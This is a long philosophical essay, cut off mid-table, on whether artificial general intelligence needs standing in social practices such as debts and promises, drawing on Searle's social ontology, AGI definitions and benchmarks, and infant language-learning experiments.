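# Does artificial general intelligence need to take part in social life, or only to recognise its patterns?

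## What is social reality, and what does it mean to inhabit it?

Social reality is the part of the world that exists because people jointly accept and uphold it. It includes money, marriages, debts and public offices, but not mountains or molecules. Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that asks what such things are, while sociologists ask how they arise and why they last. Developers of artificial intelligence have reason to care about both questions, since their systems now talk fluently about debts and marriages, and several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as a capable adult or better, though writers disagree about how capable it must be.

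People who borrow money or make promises do so as members of a community that will hold them to it. An AGI might need to be a member of such a community too, or it might do just as well by knowing how members behave. To understand the difference, we first need to know what a debt or a promise is.

### Brute facts and institutional facts

The most influential modern account comes from the American philosopher John Searle. He distinguishes brute facts, which hold whatever anybody thinks about them, from institutional facts, which hold only because a community accepts them. It is a brute fact that the earth and the moon attract each other, and they did so before there were people. For institutional facts, Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, uses the example of a twenty-dollar bill. The bill's physics and chemistry do not make it money. Legal arrangements involving the US Treasury play a part,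 but the crucial ingredient is that people regard it as money and intend it to be money.

Someone who thinks a banknote is a bus ticket is wrong, so money is not just a matter of opinion. Searle distinguishes two senses of "subjective". A pain is subjective because it exists only when somebody feels it, while the claim that Rembrandt painted better than Rubens is subjective because no inquiry will settle it. Money depends on minds, as pain does, but an accountant can find out exactly how much of it a firm has. An outsider can therefore have true, checkable knowledge of an institution whose rules mean nothing to her personally, and much of social science consists of such knowledge. This is a starting point for arguing that an AGI could get by as an observer.

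Searle builds institutional facts out of three ingredients. The first is collective intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way thoughts, desires and intentions are about something, and it is collective when people share it as a "we". A violinist in an orchestra, for example, intends to play her notes as part of *our* playing the symphony. Searle counts any fact that involves this "we" as a social fact, including a wolf pack's hunt. The second ingredient is the assignment of function, as when a person uses a stump as a chair or a group uses a log as a bench. The third is the constitutive rule, which creates the activity it governs. Chess could not exist without its rules, whereas people would still eat without table manners. Searle writes the general form of constitutive rules as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, this slip of paper (X) counts as a twenty-dollar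 bill (Y) in the United States (C).

Searle illustrates how the three combine with the example of a village wall. At first the wall keeps strangers out because it is high and solid. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones that anybody could step across. If people go on treating the line as a boundary, it still keeps strangers out, but only because they accept that it has a certain status. Searle calls this a status function, and he thinks the shift from the wall to the line of stones is what separates human institutions from the social life of other animals.

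People can build complex institutions by applying the formula to its own results, although Searle admits that it looks too simple to explain a civilisation. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making that promise counts as entering a contract. Institutions also depend on one another. A salary presupposes an employer, a bank, a currency and a tax office, none of which could function without some of the others.

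### Rights, duties and reasons

Searle argues that social reality gives people a particular kind of power. Someone who accepts that a house is hers also accepts that she has authority over it and must pay the tax on it. He calls such rights, duties, permissions and authorisations deontic powers, after the Greek word for duty. They work by giving people reasons to act that do not depend on what they feel like doing. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle uses his own lecture as an example. He has promised to give it, so when he wakes that morning he has a reason to turn up even if he would rather stay in bed or visit a museum. The obligation also lasts while nobody is thinking about it, so a promise made today for next week still holds while both parties are asleep.

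Searle also uses deontic powers to distinguish institutional facts from mere classifications. He told a lecture audience that being a nerd is not a status function because no generally accepted duties go with it. A student objected that the class nerd at his high school had to help the others with their homework, which Searle does not dispute.

He holds that none of this could exist without language, at least in the broad sense of symbols. His dog can watch a man carry a ball across a line, and its eyes receive the same light as his, but it does not see a touchdown. Nothing in the physical scene marks the crossing as a score, so somebody has to represent it as one. In the later paper he makes the stronger claim that every institutional fact is created and maintained by representations that work like declarations, in which saying a thing makes it so ("the meeting is adjourned"). The declaration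 need not be explicit. If a group keeps putting off decisions until Sally arrives, its members have made Sally the boss without anybody announcing it.

### How habits harden into institutions

Searle describes the logical form of an institution that people already accept. In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann had earlier described how that acceptance builds up. Suppose two people begin to live side by side. Each notices the other's routines and learns to expect them. Since neither is surprised by the other's next move, both can be less watchful and worry less. Gradually the routines turn into roles that somebody else could fill. If one of them cooks every morning, for example, his routine comes to be seen as the cook's.

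At this stage the arrangement is still flimsy, because the two remember how it began and could easily change it. The next generation meets it as simply the way things are, and young children cannot tell a social rule from a fact of nature. They have to go out and learn about it, much as they learn about the weather. Since they were not there when it began, adults also have to give them reasons for it, anything from a proverb to a theory of the cosmos. Berger and Luckmann use the term "socialisation" for the process by which a newcomer absorbs all this. Its first round happens in childhood, among people to whom the child is attached, and goes much deeper than later training for a job. Ordinary conversation then maintains the sense of reality this produces. A husband who wishes his wife a good day at the office is confirming, without thinking about it, a world with marriages and offices in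 it.

Berger and Luckmann give "inhabiting" social reality a more demanding meaning than Searle does. For Searle, people need only accept the rules and treat the results as reasons to act, however they came to do so. For Berger and Luckmann, a person becomes a member over years and partly internalises the institution. A machine that never had a childhood could perhaps meet Searle's conditions but not theirs.

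### Do records make a debt?

Searle's formula, "X counts as Y", fits a banknote, but it is hard to find any object that counts as a debt. Smith and Searle (2003) debate this problem in *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with the same title as Searle's 1995 book. The philosopher Barry Smith objects that an IOU only records a debt, that plenty of debts have no paper behind them, and that erasing the memory traces in people's heads would not cancel what they owe. Searle replies that he meant the formula as a reminder, not a definition. The obligation outlasts the sounds of the promise, which for him is the whole purpose of promising. By 2006 he credits Smith with the point that a corporation can exist with no physical object underneath it, and he says much the same of money in a bank account. He relies instead on a more general form, in which we accept that some person has the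 power to do something. An obligation is then a negative power that attaches directly to the debtor.

In *Documentality*, the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris replaces Searle's formula with the law "Object = Inscribed Act", meaning that a social object is an act between at least two people that has left a record, whether on paper, in a computer file or in somebody's mind. In *Constitutive Rules*, Ferraris (2018) offers recordings and documents in place of Searle's appeal to collective intentionality, and holds that they are enough to explain how and why there is a social world.

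This view has some merit. Searle himself cites the economist Hernando de Soto on landholders in countries such as Egypt who cannot borrow against their land because they have no deeds, even though their neighbours treat them as owners. On the other side, Smith imagines a painting whose owner met a family's representatives in a room in Amsterdam a century ago, and which turns up ninety years later in the family's cellar in Genoa. If an inquiry finds that the family is the rightful owner now, then it was the owner all along, including the decades when no document existed. Smith aimed the case at Searle, but it seems to be a bigger problem for Ferraris. Ferraris could answer that somebody must have remembered the transaction. But if memories count as records, his view is fairly close to Searle's, since Searle also thinks people have to represent an obligation in some form.

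This disagreement matters for machines because software already keeps the ledgers of nearly every bank. If records create debts, that software acts directly on social reality, but if debts depend on acceptance, its entries matter only because people accept them.

### A fifty-dollar loan

Ruth lends her colleague Paul fifty dollars, and Paul promises to pay her back on Friday. They write nothing down. The brute facts are that some printed paper moved from one hand to another and that two people made noises. The institutional facts are that the paper was money, the noises were a promise, Paul owes Ruth fifty dollars, and Ruth may ask for it on Friday.

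On Searle's account, a debt depends on a community accepting the general practice of promising and lending. The loan to Paul exists as an instance of that practice, even though nobody else in the office knows about it. Smith raises a harsher case, in which a murderer falsifies the land register and passes for the owner of his victim's house. Searle replies to such cases that the judgement "he isn't really the owner" itself relies on criteria that people accept, and that those criteria override the mistaken belief. By the same reasoning, Paul would still owe the money if he denied the loan and everyone believed him.

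Now add an AI system. It could stand in at least four relations to a loan like this one:

1. It recognises that a debt exists. From a transcript of the conversation, the system reports that Paul owes Ruth fifty dollars, and predicts that she will bring it up on Monday if he has not paid.
2. It converses about the debt with those involved. It reminds Paul, drafts a polite note for Ruth, or explains to each what the other probably meant.
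3. Others accept it as the debtor. Ruth lends the fifty dollars to the system itself, on its own promise, and she and her colleagues treat the system, and not its owner or manufacturer, as the one who owes.
4. It loses something if it defaults. Ruth will not lend to it again, colleagues stop relying on its word, or the office withdraws its access to the shared account.

Recognition means detecting, predicting or reproducing social patterns from the outside. An auditor recognises other people's debts all day without owing a cent of them. (Searle often uses the same word for something stronger, the attitude by which members of a community keep an institution going. "Acceptance" is a safer word for that.)

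It is harder to say whether conversation counts as participation. To participate in a social practice is to act as one of those whose acts can create obligations, and whom others can challenge and call on to answer. A system that only drafts Ruth's note does not participate in this sense. But suppose both colleagues agree to let the system decide whether Paul has paid in full. If its verdict binds them, and they can contest it and get an answer, the system is participating as an arbiter, though not as a borrower.

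Standing is the position in a practice that lets someone make promises and hold rights, and lets others hold them to account. It comes from other people, so a system would be a debtor only if those around it regarded it as one. Nothing in Searle's analysis limits standing to human beings. A corporation can sign contracts and take on debts that its shareholders are not liable for. But a corporation acts through the people who hold its offices, so this precedent doesn't settle whether a machine could have standing without people acting for it. Standing also differs from participation, which is an activity. Paul remains the debtor while he sleeps, and he participates when he pays, asks for another week or disputes the sum.

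Social stakes are what an agent can gain or lose through how others treat it, including trust, reputation, access and membership. They usually accompany standing, but either can exist without the other. If Paul is moving abroad on Thursday and cares nothing for anyone in the office, he still owes the fifty dollars but has little to lose by keeping it. The friend who introduced him to Ruth owes nothing, but may lose her trust if he keeps the money.

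AI researchers have also drawn on Searle, mostly when considering the skills of an observer. In *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024) cite him and others for the distinction between social constructs and natural kinds. They then list six abilities that make up social intelligence: social perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning, creativity (by which they mean thinking through how a social situation might have gone otherwise) and interaction. An onlooker could exercise the first five, which come from an established list. Mathur and colleagues add interaction, by which they mean engaging with others in patterns that both sides regulate. A system could do this too without anyone treating it as having obligations.

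### How a language model learns about loans

The systems for which these distinctions matter most at present are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them in two broad stages. In the first, which they call pretraining, a program cuts an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. The model's output is a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, so as to make this quantity small:

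$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that came next. Take the sentence "Paul borrowed fifty dollars and promised to pay it back". A model that gives "back" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that token (with natural logarithms), and a model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The training text includes loan contracts, court judgments, novels about debtors and complaints about friends who never paid, so a model that predicts it well has learned a good deal about how people behave around debts.

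The second stage is usually reinforcement learning. The model now writes whole answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly. Before this stage, developers often train the model to imitate sample conversations. Reinforcement learning helps turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and carries out tasks.

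A model that has gone through both stages can produce "I'll pay you back on Friday" at the right moment in a conversation. Whether it would owe anyone fifty dollars depends on more than its training, because the standing to owe a debt comes from how people treat the system once they start using it.

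## Would an AGI without social participation be an asocial intelligence?

A language model can talk fluently about loans, although nobody would accept it as a borrower. Whether such a system is asocial depends on what the word means. People use it for at least four conditions, and a system can meet some of these without meeting all of them.

### Four senses of "asocial"

An intelligence is asocial in origin if it has learned nothing from any society. It is asocial in conduct if it cannot deal with others, for example by bargaining or working with them. It is asocial in motive if it does not care how others regard it. It is asocial in standing if it is not a member of any practice, so that it cannot take on an obligation or hold a right of its own.

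A confidence trickster is asocial only in motive. He grew up among people, deals with them skilfully and can sign a lease, but he does not care what his victims think of him once he has their money. A newborn has learned almost nothing from other people and cannot bargain, but in most countries she already has a nationality and can inherit a house.

The same distinctions apply to machines. The table compares a present-day language model, a game-playing system, and an AGI that nobody has built yet. The game-playing system, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The laboratory DeepMind presented it in 2017.

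| Asocial in... | Language model | AlphaZero | Hypothetical AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | No: it learned from human text and human graders | Almost entirely | Depends on how developers train it |
| Conduct | No: it converses, explains and negotiates | Yes, away from the board | Probably not, if it can do most human work |
| Motive | Hard to say | Yes | Depends on how developers build it |
| Standing | Yes, at present | Yes | Depends on the people around it |

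Even AlphaZero's origin was not purely asocial. It never saw a human game, but its developers gave it the rules of chess, and chess is an institution in Searle's sense. In a sense it also plays against someone else, though only a copy of itself and only in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. AlphaZero has some of what Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, call competitive social intelligence, which means doing well where others compete for the same rewards. It has none of what they call cooperative social intelligence, which means doing well where others share the same rewards.

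The motives of a language model are harder to judge. Graders reward answers that people like, so the trained model often behaves as if it wanted approval. But it usually loses nothing when a user thinks badly of it, and it is unclear whether anything inside it counts as caring. Good conduct is not enough to show that it cares, since Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that an agent can perform well among others without being sociable (for example, generous, open or extroverted). The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes worries about the combination of able conduct and an indifferent motive.

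An AGI that never takes part in any practice is therefore asocial in standing, more or less by definition, although it might hold a standing that it never uses, like a shareholder who never votes. This doesn't settle whether it would be asocial in the other three senses, or whether it could be *general*.

### What do definitions of AGI ask for?

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sort existing definitions of AGI by the choices behind them. Some definitions require physical tasks, as in the test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, where a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee. Others don't require a body. Some depend only on what a system achieves, and others on whether it thinks in a human way. Definitions also differ on whether generality is necessary, whether the result must be measurable, and whether economic value is the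 right standard.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think none of these choices is neutral. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Anyone who defines AGI is partly deciding which abilities are worth having.

The dimension that matters most here is sociality, meaning whether a definition measures an agent alone or among other agents. On their reading, François Chollet's account of intelligence and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework rely on individual measurement, as do most AI benchmarks. As social definitions they list those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Blair Attard-Frost. But the label "social" covers two rather different ideas, which the authors separate in their text. Methodological individualism is about the test, and whether anyone else is in it. Ontological individualism is about what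 has the intelligence, and whether that is a single agent or a group. Bostrom belongs on the list mainly because he treats firms, countries and even humanity as a whole as things that can be more or less intelligent. (Some researchers similarly expect AGI to be a society of agents.)

Neither idea involves standing. A benchmark that placed a model in a simulated office with forty colleagues would count as a social measurement, even though none of them could hold the model accountable for anything once the test was over. Attard-Frost comes closer by treating intelligence as a performance that agents, their surroundings and the people measuring them produce together. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit, this approach may make it harder to compare systems that work in different contexts.

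Another dimension of their taxonomy, whether intelligence includes the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, may be more relevant to participation. Many definitions treat intelligence only as skill in reaching whatever goals an agent has. Under the broader definition, a machine could object to the goals its designers gave it, and objecting is something that members of a practice do. But an agent can reach a view about its goals without anybody being obliged to listen, so even this definition does not require the agent to have standing.

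An article published in The Conversation in February 2026 makes a stronger claim: comparing an AI system with an individual person is a category error, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. But people call a mathematician intelligent, and tell her apart from less able colleagues who use the same library, even though she did not invent her own language and does not referee her own papers. If dependence on a collective doesn't count against her, it is not obvious why it should count against a machine that learned from much of the same library. The article also holds that AI systems do not take part in collective reasoning. This is a better objection because it concerns what they do, not where their abilities came from.

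### A formula with room for other agents

The most precise definition on offer is mathematical. In 2005 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in words, as Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, put it: "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this into a score:

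$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could run. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones.

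Other agents fit into this scheme easily, because anything a computer could simulate can be part of μ. Ruth, who lent Paul fifty dollars, could be a subroutine. The agent asks her for a loan, and the environment returns either the money or a refusal.

But the formula has no term for standing, and it is hard to see where one could go. The formula scores π, which is the same rule whether or not anyone has ever accepted its promises. Standing can affect the score only through μ. In some environments the simulated Ruth treats the agent's word as binding and lends to it, and in others she ignores it. An agent that makes good use of her trust collects more reward. But the formula counts only reward, so in an environment where defaults go unnoticed and carry no penalty, an agent that keeps the money outscores one that pays it back.

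The weights cause a further problem. Suppose that a guessing game takes a 20-bit program and a lending game with several players takes a 40-bit one. (Both figures are invented and unrealistically small.) The guessing game then counts about a million times as much. An agent that improves its guessing by a thousandth gains about a thousand times more than one that goes from complete failure to complete success at lending. So an agent could score very close to the maximum and still be hopeless with people.

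Researchers ran into the problem when they tried to build tests from this definition. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo report that it is "virtually impossible" to randomly generate an environment that contains any social behaviour. One remedy is to add other agents deliberately. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) describes an early version with two extra agents, also generated at random, with a preference for simplicity. These agents were so simple that social behaviour was still very difficult to find. The paper notes that getting on well among bacteria or sea sponges is not what anyone means by social intelligence.

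Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo conclude that social intelligence is relative. To measure it, one must first specify who the other agents are and whether they are allies or rivals. Their definition improves on the universal score as a measure of conduct, but it does not cover standing, because the other agents matter only through their effect on the rewards.

Someone could keep the wide range of environments but drop the preference for simple ones, so that social environments could count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to simplicity as a basis for weighting environments. But someone would have to choose the new weights, and it is not clear that any choice would be better than the others.

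### General at what?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) start from nearly the same idea as Legg and Hutter, that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they deny that anyone can reduce this capacity to one number without making arbitrary choices. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model with different weights would give a very different number.

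Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the picture in which AI climbs a ladder from narrow systems, through human level, to superintelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that far exceed people at some things and fall far short at others. They call intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it does not, and they expect AI to stay strange. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Human competence also depends on the setting, since almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

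If they are right, weakness in social life is one gap among many and could not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as passing an exam about social life would not show that it has the other abilities general intelligence requires. A system is general only in relation to the goals and environments that somebody cares about, so an employer who wants a bookkeeper and a town that wants a mayor could judge the same machine differently and both be right.

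However, standing does not fit well on their list of dimensions, because it isn't an ability. Under English common law in the eighteenth century, a married woman generally could not make a contract in her own name, while her unmarried sister could. Marriage plainly did not make her less intelligent. This seems to be a strong reason to keep standing out of the definition of intelligence, but it is not a complete argument. The married woman had grown up making promises, and her neighbours still held her to many of them. Her case shows that a person can lose one kind of standing and stay as intelligent as before, but not that intelligence like hers could develop in someone who never had any standing.

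### Are large models agents at all?

So far the question has been what kind of intelligent agent a machine might be. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that this is the wrong question for today's large models, which they compare with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, losing most of the detail. A large model condenses text and pictures in a similar way. On this view, somebody who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really in touch with thousands of earlier job applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. People see a character behind the words because stories have always had this effect, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

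On this account, a large model is thoroughly social in origin, but it is no more a member of society than a library catalogue is. It would make no sense to ask whether it cares about its reputation.

The claim about origins seems correct, and it extends beyond the training text, since the models also depend on human graders and on users who know what to ask for. The claim that the models are not agents is less convincing now. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and then design new goals. They wrote in March 2025 that all AI systems attempting this were very far from human capacities, though they saw no reason in principle why a machine could not reach them.

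ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, tests several of these abilities. It puts a system in an unfamiliar environment with no instructions in words, and the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. Although these worlds are small and artificial, and working out a game's goal is different from coming up with one's own, the tasks require abilities that a library catalogue lacks.

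The argument that large models are not members of society because they are technologies also has a gap. A company is a social technology too, yet it can owe money. If large models turn out to be cultural technologies, that would explain where their abilities come from, but it would not show that they could never have standing.

### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but *Welcome to the AGI era* (Axios, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, so he is not a neutral judge. AGI Society notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

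The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to this. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he called Huang's statement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat" and said that Astra met only one or two items on his ten-point list. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The consultancy Forrester took the other side in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accusing the critics of moving the goalposts and arguing that several of Marcus's ten requirements look more like superintelligence.

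Astra's abilities are less disputed. Business Today reports that it fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises calendars and builds websites. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) adds that it can complete a job from start to finish and adapt when the user changes the requirements halfway. In all this work, Astra relies on somebody else's standing. If it orders two hundred chairs instead of twenty, the supplier will presumably bill the customer whose account it used. A secretary who made the same mistake would also be acting for the firm, but she has her own contract and can be sacked. If the firm stopped using Astra, the lost business would be OpenAI's.

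Astra meets two definitions of general intelligence that do not involve standing. The first is a weak sense that Schneider allows, in which a system handles several kinds of information and a variety of tasks. She thinks chatbots had it well before Astra. The second comes from the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI already existed. They meant, roughly, systems that take instructions over a wide variety of topics, tasks and languages.

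Stricter definitions give a different answer. Astra fails Marcus's list by his own count. What Schneider calls strict AGI requires behaviour that nobody could tell from a normal person's on ordinary cognitive tasks, which would rule out any system with an uneven profile, including one that is too good at arithmetic. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and nobody has shown that Astra does this. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. ARC Prize cautions that a top score on its benchmark does not prove that a system is AGI.

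Huang had already declared AGI once in 2026, by a test in which standing does matter. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth a billion dollars. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered "I think it's now", adding that Fridman had not said the company had to stay that valuable. Few AI researchers define AGI this way, but the test is revealing because a company consists of institutional facts. Somebody has to own the shares, sign for the bank account and answer to the tax office. An AI system could make every business decision and still need a person to do these things, and then it is debatable whether the AI started the business or the person did, using the AI as software.

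### Do social roles count as tasks?

Any definition based on work has the same ambiguity. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that a machine could perform acceptably. A system might read a case file, find the precedents and write a judgment that experienced lawyers cannot tell from a good judge's. It has then done the task if the task is to produce that text, but not if the task is to decide the case, because a case is not decided until someone with the authority to rule does so. The work of notaries, trustees and company directors also depends on their authority, as does, to a lesser degree, the work of anyone whose signature commits an employer.

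It would be odd to use the second reading to decide whether a machine is intelligent. If deciding cases were the task a system was missing, Parliament could make it more general by giving it a judge's powers, without any change to its parameters. But anyone asking whether machines can take over *all* human work has to count roles such as judge, since people are paid to hold them.

An AGI that took no part in social life would be asocial in the sense that it had no social standing, but it could still have learned everything from people and deal with them very well. It would count as general if generality requires only tasks that a system can do from outside a practice, but not if it also requires filling roles such as judge or debtor. This assumes that an outsider can do those tasks as well as a member. If some abilities develop only in those whom others hold to their word, a system without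 standing would do worse even on the tasks open to outsiders.

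## Does human intelligence depend on taking part in social life?

Every being that people so far agree is generally intelligent grew up among others who fed it, talked to it and eventually expected it to keep its promises. Humans may need this upbringing only because of their biology, or any intelligence may need it.

"Human intelligence depends on social life" can mean at least three things. The evolutionary claim is that living in groups shaped our ancestors' brains. The developmental claim is that children have to deal with other people to acquire certain abilities. The constitutive claim is that dealing with other people is itself part of understanding them, so someone who only watches cannot fully understand them.

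The evolutionary claim alone poses no problem for a machine, since its builders don't have to repeat our evolution. The developmental claim would pose one if nothing else could replace what company gives a child, and the constitutive claim implies that nothing else could.

### What toddlers can do that apes cannot

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in the 1970s that primates evolved their intelligence mainly to manage one another, because scheming companions are harder to predict than food. He called this the social function of intellect. Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist, accepts that competition may explain much of primate intelligence, but he attributes what is distinctively human to cooperation. People have the skills and motivation for what he calls shared intentionality, which includes forming joint goals, attending to things together, and telling each other things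 simply to share them. Tomasello cites Searle's similar idea of collective intentionality. Because people learn through one another, tools and symbols can improve over generations. On this account, a human alone would have little advantage over other primates in raw brainpower.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested a version of this idea. They gave the same battery of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children who could not yet read and had not been to school. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, but better than both kinds of ape on problems about the social world. If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have done better on both kinds of problem.

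However, Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers deliberately chose an age at which children's physical skills are about level with those of chimpanzees. The tie on physical tasks was partly a product of this choice, so the informative result is the gap on the social tasks. This gap suggests that social skills come early. It doesn't show that they later produce the other skills, as the theory requires, because the researchers compared the species at only one age. An ape tested by a human also has to read the intentions of another species, while a child reads those of her own.

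Herrmann and colleagues say that these skills are for "participating and exchanging knowledge in cultural groups". But all the children had already spent two and a half years in such a group, so we cannot learn from the comparison what a child without that experience would be like.

### Five hours of Mandarin

To test the developmental claim, researchers have to vary the social contact while keeping the information the same. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, came close to this. Young infants can hear the differences between speech sounds in any language, but between six and twelve months they lose much of this ability for languages that nobody speaks around them. Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old Americans from English-speaking homes twelve 25-minute sessions with native Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with toys. A control group had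 the same sessions in English.

Afterwards the infants heard one Mandarin syllable repeatedly and had to turn their heads when it changed to a similar syllable, a difference that English does not use. Random responses would score 50%. The ten infants who completed the Mandarin sessions scored 65.7% on average, and the eleven controls scored 56.7%. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

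New groups of infants then received the same material from the same speakers on professionally made DVDs. Fifteen infants watched and heard the recordings, and 13 only heard them. Neither group did better than the English controls, although they heard about 50% more Mandarin syllables than the infants who met the speakers in person (roughly 50,000 against 33,000). The in-person group's advantage therefore could not have come from hearing more Mandarin.

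The live group's advantage could have come from attention. On a five-point scale, observers rated infants' attention at 3.5 with a live Mandarin speaker, 2.8 with a video and 1.5 with sound alone. Kuhl and colleagues point out that the video group attended more than the sound-only group but learned no more. But attention may help only above a certain level, and the groups are too small to settle this. The live speakers also made eye contact, used the infants' names and looked at the toys they were naming. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these mattered, or whether the speaker had to respond to the infant at all.

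A later experiment with 31 nine-month-olds tested the effect of company without teaching. UConn's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes how Kuhl and two colleagues let infants start foreign-language videos by touching a screen, either alone or next to another infant. Brain recordings showed more mature processing of the sounds in the infants who had a partner, and the effect was larger when they had more new partners. Neither the amount of exposure nor the number of touches explained this. A nine-month-old partner could not have taught the language, so Kuhl's explanation is that company raises arousal, which improves learning. A language model has no arousal to raise, since its developers set how strongly each example changes its parameters.

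In the original paper, Kuhl and colleagues suggested another explanation. An infant hears door slams and birdsong as well as speech, and a preference for learning from live people would help her pick out the speech. Kuhl later developed this into the theory that the social brain "gates" speech learning, in *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?* Such a gate is useful to a learner who has to sort through everything she hears, but it matters much less to a system whose developers have already chosen the text.

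Infants can learn some things at this age without social interaction. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, infants of eight to ten months regained their sensitivity to faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and twelve-month-olds regained theirs to foreign musical rhythms from a CD that played at home while their parents went about their routines. The evidence from songbirds, which Kuhl and colleagues offer as a parallel, is mixed. Young zebra finches normally need to interact with a tutor, but they also learn songs that they play to themselves by pressing a key, so they apparently don't need a partner, though they do have to be active.

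### Does a responsive screen count as company?

Kuhl's DVDs could not respond to the infants, whereas a person on video chat can. In *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013) taught new verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. Some met the speaker in person, some talked to her over video chat, and others watched a recording of her chatting with another child. Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds* reports that the toddlers could learn from video chat, and concludes that responsiveness is what matters, even through a screen. Psychologists call this responsiveness "contingency", because what the speaker does depends on what the child has just done.

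In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) tested this with 176 toddlers and got a less encouraging result. They varied responsiveness separately from physical presence. A speaker put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a transparent bin, then looked into the bucket and said "I see a modi!" To learn the word, the child had to follow the speaker's gaze and ignore the object in plain view. The responsive speaker used the child's name and paused if the child's attention wandered. The unresponsive one smiled and talked on schedule, whatever the child did. Each child then had to pick out the modi four times, so guessing would score 2 on average.

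| Speaker | Average score at 24 months | Average score at 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On video, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On video, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

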